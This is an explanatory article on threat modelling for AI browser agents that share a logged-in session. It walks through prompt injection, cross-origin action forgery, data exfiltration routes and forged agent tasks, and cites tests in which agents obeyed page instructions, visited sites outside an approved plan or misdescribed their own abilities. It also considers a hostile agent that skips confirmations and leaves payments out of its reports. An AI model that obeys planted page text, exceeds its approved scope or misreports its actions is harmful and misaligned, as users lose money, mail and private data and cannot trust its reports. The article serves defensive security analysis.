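# Threat modelling for AI agents that share a browser session: how one tab's content can misuse another tab's data and tools

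## How browsers keep sites apart, and what an agent changes

A browser agent is a program that uses a language model to read web pages and to click, type, navigate or call tools for the user. Some agents come as whole browsers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, are extensions to a browser the user already has. An agent planning a holiday may open tabs to compare routes, book a restaurant and add the dates to a calendar. It does all this in the user's session, meaning the running browser profile with its open tabs, cookies and logged-in accounts.

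A threat model lists who or what could cause harm in such a set-up, what they could reach, and which checks, if any, stand in the way. Browsers have had such checks for some thirty years, and they work well against hostile scripts, the danger they were mainly designed for. An agent can do the same harm as a hostile script without being a script, so it helps to know what those checks examine.

### Origins and the same-origin check

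Browsers sort web content by origin. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. The scheme is the part before the colon, usually http or its encrypted version https; the host name identifies the server; the port is a number that picks out one service on that server. Most addresses leave the port out, and the browser then assumes 80 for http and 443 for https. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page w as

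o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w)).

Under the same-origin policy, a script on one page may read another page only if the two origins match in all three parts. Take a page at `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`, whose origin is (http, www.example.com, 80). Wang and colleagues compare it with four other addresses:

| Second address | Its origin | Same origin? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | (http, www.example.com, 80) | Yes | Only the path differs, and the path does not count |
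| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | (https, www.example.com, 443) | No | Different scheme, and so a different default port |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | (http, example.com, 80) | No | Different host name |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | (http, www.example.com, 8080) | No | Different port |

The addresses in the second row have different origins because their schemes differ, even though both may lead to the same page on the same machine. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, explains that someone who controls the network can tamper with an unencrypted page. If browsers ignored the scheme, the tampered page could then access the encrypted one.

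The first row matters more for agents. The path isn't part of the origin, so everything on a host shares one origin, whoever wrote it. Barth's example is a university that hosts all its students' pages under one host name, which gives every student's site the same origin. Similarly, strangers write much of the text in a web forum or webmail inbox, and the browser gives it all the site's origin.

A script takes the origin of the page that loads it, wherever the script file came from. A frame, which is a page shown inside another page, keeps the origin of its own address, as *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter in Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, explains. An advertisement in a frame therefore cannot read the article around it. Barth also notes that the policy generally forbids reading from another origin but allows sending to one, because links and forms depend on it.

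### Cookies, logins and two old attacks

Web servers do not by themselves remember who made the last request, so they give the browser a cookie, a short string that the browser returns with later requests. In an example in *Cookies*, a draft of the cookie specification (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2024), the string is a session identifier. The server looks up the account linked to the identifier and treats the request as coming from that account's owner. A later version of *Cookies* (Bingler, 2026) suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for an identifier, so a login can easily outlast the tab in which the user typed the password.

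When a user has a bank open in one tab and an unknown site in the next, the unknown site's scripts cannot read the bank's page, stored data or cookies. They can send the bank a request, but they cannot read the reply. That is why a user could keep both sites open side by side. The same-origin policy behind these limits dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. The security researcher Franziska Roesner recalls that in the 1990s merely visiting a bad site could expose a user to attack. Two attacks still worked despite the policy.

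Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits the fact that browsers let one site send requests to another. A University of Calgary lecture gives the example of a user who logs in to a bank and, without logging out, visits a malicious site. That site contains a form addressed to the bank's bill-payment page, with the recipient already filled in. When the form is submitted, the browser attaches the bank's cookie, as it does for other requests to the bank, so the request looks like the customer's own. The attacker does not need to read anything from the bank. Sites have two main defences. A server can mark its cookies "SameSite", which in strict mode makes the browser withhold them from requests that begin on another site. It can also put a secret value, called a CSRF token, in its own forms and reject any request without it. The attacker's page cannot read the token, so it cannot include it in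 the forged request.

In cross-site scripting, or XSS, the attacker gets a script into one of the victim site's own pages, for instance through a comment field that doesn't filter out code. The script runs with the site's origin, so it passes the same-origin check and can read whatever the page can. Barth gives medical records as an example. The script can then send what it has read to the attacker, because the browser allows pages to send data to other origins. The site is largely responsible for preventing this, by making sure that text from visitors never runs as code.

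### The agent's loop and its history

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that browser agents share. The agent gathers the content of the current page and passes it to a language model together with the user's task. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The agent carries it out, looks at the page again and repeats the cycle until the task is done. Some agents read the page's underlying structure, some take screenshots, and some do both. Agents act mostly by clicking and typing, though pages can also offer them named functions through WebMCP, a draft browser interface.

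To keep track of a task with many steps, the agent needs a record of what has happened, which Wang and colleagues call the interaction history. It contains the user's instructions, what the agent observed, and how it responded at each step, so it mixes text from different origins. For example, a card number that the agent read on one site is still in the history when the agent moves on to the next. The browser labels pages and scripts with their origins but doesn't label the text in a model's context, so the same-origin check has no origins to compare.

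### From text on one page to an action on another

Suppose a user is logged in to their mailbox in one tab and asks an agent to summarise a forum discussion in another. If the agent can reach both tabs, which not every product allows, an attack can run as follows.

1. The attacker posts a comment on the forum that contains an instruction meant for agents. It is plain text, so a filter against malicious scripts finds nothing to remove.
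2. The agent reads the page, comment included, because the user asked for a summary of the discussion.
3. The model receives the user's request and the comment together. It takes the comment as part of its instructions and changes its plan.
4. The agent switches to the mailbox tab, where the user is already logged in.
5. The agent writes and sends a message, or changes a setting, using the mailbox's own buttons.

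No script from the forum has accessed the mailbox. The browser allowed each step for a reason that is sound when a person is at the keyboard. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, call the outcome cross-origin action forgery, or action forgery for short, and compare it with CSRF. The two are similar, but the usual CSRF defences do not stop action forgery here, because the request in step 5 starts on the mailbox's own page. The browser therefore includes the SameSite cookies, and the form already contains a valid CSRF token.

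Data can cross between sites in much the same way. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's worked example, the user visits an attacker's page that displays a second site in a frame, and asks the agent for a summary. The agent includes the frame's content in the summary, follows the planted instructions, and enters the summary into a self-submitting form on the attacker's page. This attack works only if the second site permits framing and its cookies work inside a frame, and sensitive sites usually block one or the other. The two researchers are more worried about the reverse case, in which a malicious advertisement in a frame gets the agent to hand over the content of the page around it. Both attacks worked in their tests of ChatGPT Atlas's Agent Mode in January and February 2026.

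OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The demonstration shows that data crosses between sites once the agent obeys the page, but it gives little evidence of how often an agent would obey a page unprompted. Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence on that question. They disguised planted instructions as helpful advice about the user's task and reported success rates of 80 to 100 percent across their attacks on four agents. They tested agents from 2025, and both the models and their safeguards have changed since.

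Users have always been free to copy text from one tab to another, so one could argue that an agent doing this for them does not break the same-origin policy. Wang and colleagues count a transfer as a violation if software makes it without the user's explicit involvement, but not if the user makes it or knowingly approves it. This distinction seems right, but it is hard to apply from inside a browser. When an agent pastes an address from a mailbox into a shop's order form, the keystrokes are the same whether it is following the user's request or an instruction in a stranger's comment.

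### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Step 3 is a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in content the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database runs user input as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that this happens because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Telling the model to ignore commands in web pages helps only some of the time, because the outcome varies from run to run and an attacker can keep rewording the text indefinitely.

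Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its own rules, typically to produce output its vendor doesn't want. Developers who confuse the two tend to think prompt injection only causes embarrassing chatbot output and conclude that it doesn't concern them, but in a browser session the user can lose money or email to it.

An older idea, the confused deputy, explains why the agent's obedience does so much damage. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and ends up using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the term to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler with permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the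 company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Banning that one file name would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain new ones. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

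A browser agent acts with the user's authority at every site where the user is logged in, but a stranger's text may determine which site, button and recipient it chooses. In CSRF, too, the attacker picks the target and the browser supplies the permission, and Bingler treats "confused deputy" as another name for it. The agent is worse placed than Tymshare's compiler in one respect, because the compiler received the user's file name as a separate input, while a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same stream.

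### Willison's three-part test

Under Willison's test, an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who gets text in front of such an agent can have it fetch the data and pass it on. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Willison notes that vendors fixed almost all the published cases promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out.

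A browser session has all three from the start: private data in logged-in tabs, potentially untrusted text on nearly any page, and ways to send data out. A mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted text, because anyone can write to it. Blocking every way out is particularly hard because a browser has to make outside requests to work. Willison counts even loading an image or showing the user a link as a way out, since the web address can carry stolen data.

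Willison's test covers only data theft. Action forgery needs just untrusted content and the power to act under the user's account, so an agent that passes the test could still be made to delete mail or pay a stranger's invoice without leaking any private data.

### Three causes of harm

Most of the examples so far begin with an attacker's text, but harm in a shared session can also have other causes. A threat model has to treat each cause separately because a defence against one may do nothing to prevent another.

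**An attacker can use content to mislead an agent** that is trying to do the user's task. The attacker is a third party who may own the page, or may only be able to post a comment on it. Wang and colleagues call the site that data comes from the source and the site it ends up on the sink. They call the transfer a "proactive" violation when text planted on the sink site causes it.

**An agent can break the separation between sites without any attacker.** Wang and colleagues call such violations "passive", and have measured violations both with and without an attacker. In their example, the user asks the agent to summarise a page and type the summary into a text box there. The page contains a frame from another site. The agent summarises everything it can see and types the other site's data into the text box, although the user never asked for a transfer. A detector for malicious instructions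 would miss this because no such instructions are present. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a milder case in ChatGPT Atlas. When they asked it to combine two tabs they had labelled for it, it sometimes answered with material from pages it had visited earlier.

**The agent itself may be hostile or pursue a goal the user did not set.** Its maker may have built it to steal, someone may have tampered with it, or its training may have given it aims other than the user's. Hardy mentions the Trojan horse as the companion problem to the confused deputy. With a Trojan horse, the user gives a program authority by running it, and that program may be the attacker. The two main threat models above leave this case out. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the agent's code, and Wang and colleagues assume one who can only query the agent and plant text on a page.

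The third cause, a hostile agent, limits which checks are useful. A misled or careless agent will usually still ask before a payment if its instructions require it, and its account of what it did is of some use as evidence. A hostile agent can skip the question or phrase it so that the user says yes, and it can leave the payment out of its report. Protection against such an agent has to come from checks in the browser or at the site that it cannot switch off or persuade someone to waive. The record alone may not show which cause was at work. For example, a log entry showing that the agent typed an account number into an unfamiliar form is consistent with all three.

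## List the agents in the session and what each can see and do

The threat model starts with a list of every agent that can reach the open tabs, recording what each agent can read, what it can change, and who can give it a task. Product names are a poor guide to this. Two assistants may both sit in a side panel and offer to summarise a page, yet differ completely in what else they can reach. Some agents can also work in a session with no panel open.

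### Four ways into a session

An agent may be built into the browser, installed as an extension, embedded in a web page, or run in a separate program that controls the browser.

Agents built into browsers include Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge and Leo in Brave. *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, describes how several of them work. Edge's panel is an internal browser page with special privileges that loads the Copilot website in a frame. Brave loads Leo's interface from the browser's own files. Perplexity's Comet relies on three extensions that Perplexity installs with the browser and that the user cannot remove from the usual extensions page. Comet's agent extension holds Chrome's "debugger" permission, which lets it click, scroll and type in the browser. A built-in agent may therefore be an extension that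 the user never saw a permission prompt for.

With an ordinary extension, the user does see a permission prompt, which is probably the best single source for an inventory. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide to the extension for the company's coding agent, lists the permissions that Chrome may ask for, including reading and changing all data on all websites, reading the browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices, and using the page debugger. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* has a similar list, with one permission for opening, closing and switching tabs and another for running tasks on a schedule.

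An agent's permissions don't show which tools its maker has built on top of them. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of an early version of that product, took the tool list from the instructions the product gives its model. One tool listed the network requests a tab had made, which can expose login tokens. Others read the developer console and ran JavaScript in the open page. Zenity Labs also found no setting for running the agent without the user's logins.

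An agent can also be part of a page, like the chat assistant on a shop's website. Browsers treat it like any other script or frame, so the same-origin policy confines it to the shop's own content and the user's account there. It cannot read the mailbox in the next tab, for example. It runs only while the page is open. However, its replies are page text, which an agent with wider access may read.

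The last kind runs outside the browser and controls it through an automation framework such as Playwright or through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface made for developer tools. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) calls such agents non-native and gives Browser Use as an example. They can work in an empty browser with no logins or attach to the one the user already has open. To attach an agent to Chrome, according to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, the user turns on remote debugging, adds an option to the agent's configuration, and clicks Allow in a dialog. The dialog, shown in Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP*, asks for permission to start a remote debugging session. A user could easily take that for a technical matter, but Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* warns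 that an agent connected to a signed-in browser can in effect act on the user's behalf.

### Two agents in one session

A browser session can include more than one agent. Many Chrome users already have Gemini, which can draw on up to ten open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*). Gemini can also act on pages through auto browse, which Google extended in December to subscribers on a cheaper plan in the US and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). The same user can install OpenAI's ChatGPT extension and let it control tabs, a feature that dates to October (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs*).

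Both agents then work with the same cookies and logins, and if they share a tab, each can read what the other has typed there. One extension may also be able to command another extension's agent. *Open Sesame!*, by aicentral, describes a May 2026 demonstration in which this happened to Claude in Chrome.

The inventory should list everything that can start an agent in this browser profile, even when the agent's panel is closed, because idle agents are easy to miss. For example, the user can start Claude in Chrome from the side panel, Anthropic's desktop app or Anthropic's coding tool, and can schedule tasks to run daily or weekly.

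Some agents belong to a different session. ChatGPT's desktop app contains its own browser, which keeps its own cookies and logins. A user who has signed in to a site in Chrome may have to sign in again there, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. For tasks that need the user's existing logins and open tabs, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the Codex extension instead. The built-in browser and the extension need separate entries because only the extension can reach a bank login the user left open in Chrome.

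### What seven products did in the Washington tests

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, for a total of eight set-ups. They asked what an agent reads, what it does on a page, and what it carries over from one chat to the next.

Each test page contained a sentence about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. The main page mentioned cats, a frame inside it mentioned horses, and a page in another tab mentioned koalas. The researchers then asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If it answered "cats and horses," it had read the frame. The researchers ran the test with both pages on the same domain and again with them on different domains, to see whether the agent treated another site's content differently. They also put other animals in hidden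 parts of the page, or showed them only to visitors with a certain cookie.

To test whether the agent could read passwords, they typed a word into a password field, where the screen shows only dots, and asked the agent what the word was. To test whether it could act on a page, they asked it to fill in text fields. They also gave it a page with a plain instruction to fill in the fields, and told it to do whatever the page asked.

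| Product | Reads another site's tab | Reads another site's frame | Reads a masked password | Types text when the user asks | Runs its own script in a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Only through chat memory | No | No | After permission to switch to Agent Mode | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | No |
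| Chrome with Gemini | With permission | Yes | No | Yes, through auto browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | No | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

A "yes" in this table is stronger evidence than a "no". The researchers recorded a yes if the agent succeeded even once. After a failure, they tried at least three more times, each in a new chat. An agent that succeeds in one out of five independent attempts, on average, would still fail four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, ran in a mode that skipped confirmations, and Atlas's Agent Mode had access to the user's logins, so the results show what these agents could reach under permissive settings.

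Brave, Chrome and Claude for Chrome read other tabs only if the user included them in the request. Edge read tabs from any site without this restriction. Comet read a second tab from the same site but not one from a different site, so it was the only product whose tab access was consistent with the same-origin policy.

No product treated frames from the page's own site differently from frames from other sites. Four set-ups read every frame, and the other four read none. Reading every frame weakens the permission step in Chrome and in Claude for Chrome, because a user who lets the agent read one tab also lets it read any advertisement or payment form that another company has placed inside the page. The permission prompt doesn't have to mention this embedded content.

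What an agent sees also depends on whether it works from the page's underlying structure, picking a button by its identifier, or from screenshots, picking a position on the screen. Claude for Chrome seems to have used both. It read a masked password, which a screenshot would show only as dots, so it must have had access to the page's structure. But in another site's frame it missed text outside the visible area, which suggests it was working from a screenshot there. An inventory entry of just "reads the page" would hide this difference, which matters for attacks. Claude for Chrome and both versions of Atlas picked up elements that the page hid from the user, so on some pages they read text that a person checking the screen would not have seen.

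The ability to run script is more dangerous than the others because the script runs with the page's own rights, much like an attacker's script in cross-site scripting. At the researchers' request, Claude for Chrome used JavaScript to make a harmless change to the background colour of a page and of a frame from another site. In advice to users updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned particularly against Claude for Chrome because it can run script. They also put Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini among the riskier products, and credited Brave, Edge and Firefox with stronger security. Edge belongs in the second group, even though it read every tab, only because Copilot could not act on pages and so had fewer ways to pass on what it had read.

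### When the agent cannot and when it will not

Firefox never sends its assistant the contents of frames. When the user clicks "Summarize page", the browser writes a prompt containing the text of the main page and leaves out everything in the frames. Because the architecture keeps that content from the model, no wording on the page can get the model to reveal it.

When a page instructed the agents to fill in the text fields, Atlas in Agent Mode obeyed. Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet did not, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute to the models' guardrails. One reply cited security rules against following instructions in web content. All three agents typed text when the user asked, so only the model's judgement about whose instruction it was stopped them. The test instruction was crude, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner say more skilful wording might have worked.

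It is hard to tell these limits apart from outside, and asking the agent is not reliable. When Varonis asked Edge's Copilot to go to Google's home page, it replied that it could not navigate directly. Varonis then found a navigation function in the panel's code and used it to open Google. The researchers had to run their command from within Microsoft's Copilot website, which an ordinary page cannot do. But the test shows that Copilot's answer described the chat feature and not the software underneath, and Microsoft could enable the software's other functions with an update.

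It is also unclear whether software enforces the plan that a user approves on an approval screen. Zenity Labs tested an early version of Claude in Chrome in the mode that asks before acting. The agent proposed a plan to summarise a page, the user approved it, and the agent then also visited Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. No attacker was involved. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now promises that Claude will use only the websites in the plan and will ask before adding another. Anthropic may well have tightened the mechanism since the test, but the guide does not say whether software blocks other sites or the model has only learned to avoid them.

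Anthropic offers an integration with the password manager 1Password, which fills in a login directly so that Claude never sees the password. That would be a good architectural limit. But in the February tests, Claude for Chrome could read a password field after someone had filled it in. A short test would settle whether it can still do so when 1Password fills in the field.

For each restricted action, an inventory can record that the agent *cannot* do it, *asks first* or *declines*. "Cannot" needs evidence from code, a permission list or network traffic. If the only evidence is that the agent refused, the entry should read "declines", and the rest of the threat model should assume that an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

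### What has changed since February

Several rows of the Washington table are already out of date. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced in July that it would shut Atlas on 9 August. Atlas was the only product on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had shown a complete data theft. Some of its agent features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026), so former Atlas users may now have them elsewhere, with different access. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* describes the extension's side panel, which can now work with the user's open tabs.

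The Codex extension prompts the user before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for one chat or permanently. OpenAI bases this prompt on the host name, which is slightly broader than an origin because it ignores the scheme and port. More importantly, approving a forum's host approves everything that strangers have posted there. Another setting turns off the website prompts. Access to browsing history is stricter, because the extension must request it each time and the user can't allow it permanently.

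Claude in Chrome now has three modes. The Washington tests used the one now called "Skip all approvals", but the side panel starts in "Automatically approve", in which Claude reviews each action and blocks those it judges unsafe. In every mode, Anthropic bars purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions and obeying instructions found in emails or web pages. To let Claude work with several tabs at once, the user drags them into a coloured tab group, which shows which tabs it can reach. These are improvements on the tested set-up, but the review belongs under "declines" because it relies on a model's judgement.

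Gemini gained auto browse during the study, and the table reflects that. Varonis wrote in April that it still found no autonomous action in Edge or Brave. The February results for Firefox and Comet are only a starting point. The Washington test pages are public and need only two domains, so checking a current browser version by hand is easy and probably worth doing after any major update.

### Marking the boundaries

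Besides a list of abilities, the threat model needs trust boundaries to show where something can go wrong. Data or commands should cross these boundaries only after a check. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited several products, divides the setting into four types of zone in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*: the chat context (the agent's conversation, loop and local state), third-party servers (usually those of the company that runs the model), each origin the user visits, which is a separate zone, and the rest of the internet. Trail of Bits names four ways data can improperly cross between zones and demonstrated attacks using each.

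INJECTION is untrusted text entering the chat context. The researchers put an invented history of the space race in a public text snippet on GitHub, and the agent then told the user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The text also made the agent describe the document as something harmless if the user asked for a summary. The attack stole nothing, but it gave the user a false answer with no sign of its source.

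CTX_IN, for "context in", is the movement of private data from a website into the chat context. In the demonstration, planted text sent the agent to another site where the user was logged in, and the agent read the user's name there. The browser automatically attached the login cookies to the agent's request. Ordinary tasks also move private data into the context, since an agent cannot summarise a mailbox without reading it. If the model runs on another company's servers, the mail goes there too.

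CTX_OUT means sending chat content to the outside world. The agent sent the user's name to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained it. Some products allow requests only to approved sites, so the researchers also tried putting the data in an invented subdomain of an approved site. When the computer looks up that subdomain, it sends the name over the network, where anyone watching unencrypted lookups can read it, even if the site never answers.

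REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") runs from the chat context into the user's websites. The researchers made a page containing a one-time login link for an account that the attacker controls. When asked to summarise the page, the agent opened the link, which silently logged the user into the attacker's account. The attacker could then read anything the user typed there in the belief that the account was their own.

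Stealing the user's name required INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT together, and these correspond to the three parts of Willison's test. The test has no counterpart to REV_CTX_IN, which covers the agent changing something on a site and therefore includes action forgery.

Trail of Bits does not name the products, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it gives no success rates. The demonstrations show that each crossing is possible in some real product but give little indication of how often an attack would work. The classes are still useful because we can apply them to each tool. A tool that reads pages allows INJECTION, and on a logged-in page it also allows CTX_IN. A tool that opens web addresses allows CTX_OUT. The scheme has only one chat context, so a shared session with two agents needs a second, and the two agents often come from different companies.

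### Who can give the agent a task

So far the attacker has had to persuade the model. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) examines whether an attacker could skip that step in two open-source agentic browsers and seven agentic extensions.

Modern browsers run each site in its own renderer process, a separate program that draws the page and runs its scripts. This separation, called site isolation, is a second line of defence behind the same-origin policy. If an attacker's page exploits a bug to take over its renderer, it needs another bug to escape that process and reach other sites. Agents need to cross this separation to be useful. In the paper's example, a BrowserOS user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks for an email summarising the article. The agent has to read one site, send the text to a model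 and write to the other site.

Lee and colleagues found broadly the same design in all nine products. The part that takes the user's requests and communicates with the model runs in protected processes, separate from the renderers, and exchanges messages with them. The protected part did not check which component had sent a message announcing a new task. An attacker who had taken over the renderer of their own page could therefore send such a message, and the model would receive it as if the user had typed it.

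Eight of the nine products accepted these forged tasks. WebPilot was the exception because it could do little beyond summarising. Three products, including BrowserOS, would click, navigate and type on other sites at the attacker's command. In one demonstration, BrowserOS fetched the abstract of a submitted paper from a test copy of a conference website and sent it to the attacker. In a related attack, the attacker requested the agent's stored data, which worked on all nine products. Seven exposed the key to the user's model service, which an attacker could use at the user's expense.

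The attacker must first break into a renderer process, which is hard. The researchers did so with known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that would not have worked on an up-to-date browser. But they count an average of at least one Chrome flaw every two months between 2023 and 2025 that allowed this kind of break-in. Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers run weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches. The threat is therefore more realistic for a small vendor's browser than for Chrome itself.

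BrowserOS later changed its design so that requests go to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that this made the attack easier, because an ordinary web page could send forged tasks to that server without exploiting a browser bug.

Larger products have such channels too. According to Varonis, Comet's extension accepts commands from a list of approved web domains, such as Perplexity's own, and Edge's panel accepts them from the Copilot website. A cross-site scripting flaw on one of those sites could let an attacker command the browser directly, without the request going through the model. Comet does guard against a simpler attack, in which a link carries a ready-made prompt, by switching off the agent's tools for those prompts. This safeguard worked when Varonis tested it. Each entry in the inventory should therefore list where tasks can come from, including the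 vendor's websites and any local server.

### The inventory for a sample session

In this example, a user is logged in to a webmail account, a bank and a public forum, each open in its own tab. The browser has a built-in assistant. The user has installed a shopping extension with its own agent, which looks for discount codes and fills in orders. Both agents are invented, but each has rights that some real product has.

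The assistant can read the tab the user is looking at, currently the forum, and the browser withholds the other tabs until the user shares them. The user granted the shopping extension access to all websites when installing it, though its maker instructs the model to work only on shops. Two of the sites offer page tools, which only the assistant can call in this browser.

| Agent and right | Webmail | Bank | Forum |
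|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant: read | After the user shares the tab | After the user shares the tab | Yes |
| Assistant: write | In a shared tab; the model asks before sending | In a shared tab; the model asks before paying | Yes |
| Assistant: page tools | Search mail, save a draft | None | Search threads, post a reply |
| Shopping agent: read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping agent: write | Yes, including by script | Yes, including by script | Yes, including by script |
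| Shopping agent: page tools | None | None | None |

The table has "yes" in the shopping extension's cells because the browser would let its agent into the bank's site. The extension's description suggests "no", but the limit to shopping sites is only an instruction to a model. Real products vary. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Anthropic blocks its agent from sensitive sites such as banks. If software enforces a block like that, the bank column would change to "no".

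The assistant takes tasks from the user through its panel. The shopping agent takes them from its own panel and from its maker's website, so a flaw on that website could affect the user's bank account even if the user never shops there. The two agents send what they read to models on different companies' servers.

Untrusted text enters through the forum, though any stranger can also email the user. The bank and the mailbox hold the private data and are where an agent could do damage. The browser keeps the assistant from going from the forum to the bank until the user shares the bank tab. Once the user shares it for a legitimate reason, such as comparing a payment with an invoice in the mailbox, that check is gone. The shopping agent faces no such check. The two agents can also pass text to each other through drafts in the mailbox. Once the user has shared the mailbox tab, the assistant can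 save a draft that the shopping agent can read, and the shopping agent can edit a draft that the assistant will later read as part of the user's mail.

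## Check the tools that web pages offer to agents

The webmail account and the forum in the sample session both offer page tools, which an agent can call instead of clicking through the site. Each tool acts under the user's login. The agent's model also reads each tool's name, description and result, so whoever controls that text can influence the agent.

### How a page registers a tool

WebMCP, the draft browser interface for page tools, has editors from Google and Microsoft. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, describes two ways to use it. With the declarative interface, a developer adds attributes to an ordinary HTML form, and the browser turns the form into a tool. With the imperative interface, a script on the page registers a JavaScript function. A script for the forum's search tool could look like this:

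```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'search_threads',
  description: 'Search this forum and return matching posts',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: { query: { type: 'string' } },
    required: ['query']
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true, untrustedContentHint: true },
  execute: async ({ query }) => searchForum(query)
});
```

The name and description tell the model what the tool is for. The input schema lists the inputs and their types, here a single piece of text. The annotations are hints about how carefully to treat the tool, and `execute` holds the function that does the work. *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents* describes the rest as a loop with the browser in the middle:

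1. The page registers its tools.
2. The agent gets the list of tools on that page, and their names, descriptions and schemas go to the model.
3. The model picks a tool that seems to fit the user's request and fills in the inputs.
4. The browser has the page run the function and hands the result back to the agent, which reads it before deciding what to do next.

A tool's function runs inside the page and has the same access as the site's own scripts. If the user is logged in, its requests to the server carry the user's cookies. The usual defences against cross-site request forgery don't help, just as they don't when an agent clicks a button.

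The user may not see any of this happen. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) points out that the add-to-cart example in the WebMCP draft sends its request straight to the server without interacting with the page. Chrome for Developers nevertheless presents visible execution as one of WebMCP's advantages.

In a session with two agents, both may be able to call a tool that the site meant for only one. The group writing the draft decided in March to let agents outside the browser's own software list and run page tools, according to the minutes in *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. Members discussed letting a site reserve tools for particular agents, or locking other agents out while one is working. They chose to start with a single list that every agent can see and to leave room for filters later.

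### What the browser enforces

Only the WebMCP safeguards that are rules in the browser's code can protect against a hostile page, because the others are statements that the page makes about itself.

WebMCP works only on pages loaded over a secure connection. The browser also applies a permissions policy, which lets a page decide what features its frames may use. By default, a page and any frames from its own origin can register tools, but frames from other origins cannot. The page can allow a frame from another origin to register tools by adding `allow="tools"` to it. Searchfox, a site for browsing Firefox's source code, lists conformance tests for both rules.

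The policy stops an advertisement in another site's frame from registering tools, but it doesn't stop an advertising script that the site loads directly into its page, because that script has the page's origin.

By default, other websites cannot observe or call a page's tools, even when one site embeds the other. A page can make exceptions by listing trusted origins in the `exposedTo` option when it registers a tool. Security guidance from Chrome for Developers, last updated in September 2026, advises site owners to list only origins with which they would share the data directly. Even a read-only tool can reveal information about a user, such as their favourite products.

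The `exposedTo` option restricts websites but not agents. Johann Hofmann raised this gap at an April meeting of the group, recorded in another *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). If a bank offers a payment tool, an attacker's page without permission to call it can still use a convincing prompt injection to make the agent call it. Hofmann wanted tools in frames hidden from both agents and other sites unless the site chose otherwise. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the proposal's main contacts, replied that an attacker could also trick a user into taking the same action. That is true, but the user would at least be looking at the bank's page. The group adopted `exposedTo`, and according to Chrome's guidance, registering a tool makes it available to agents by default.

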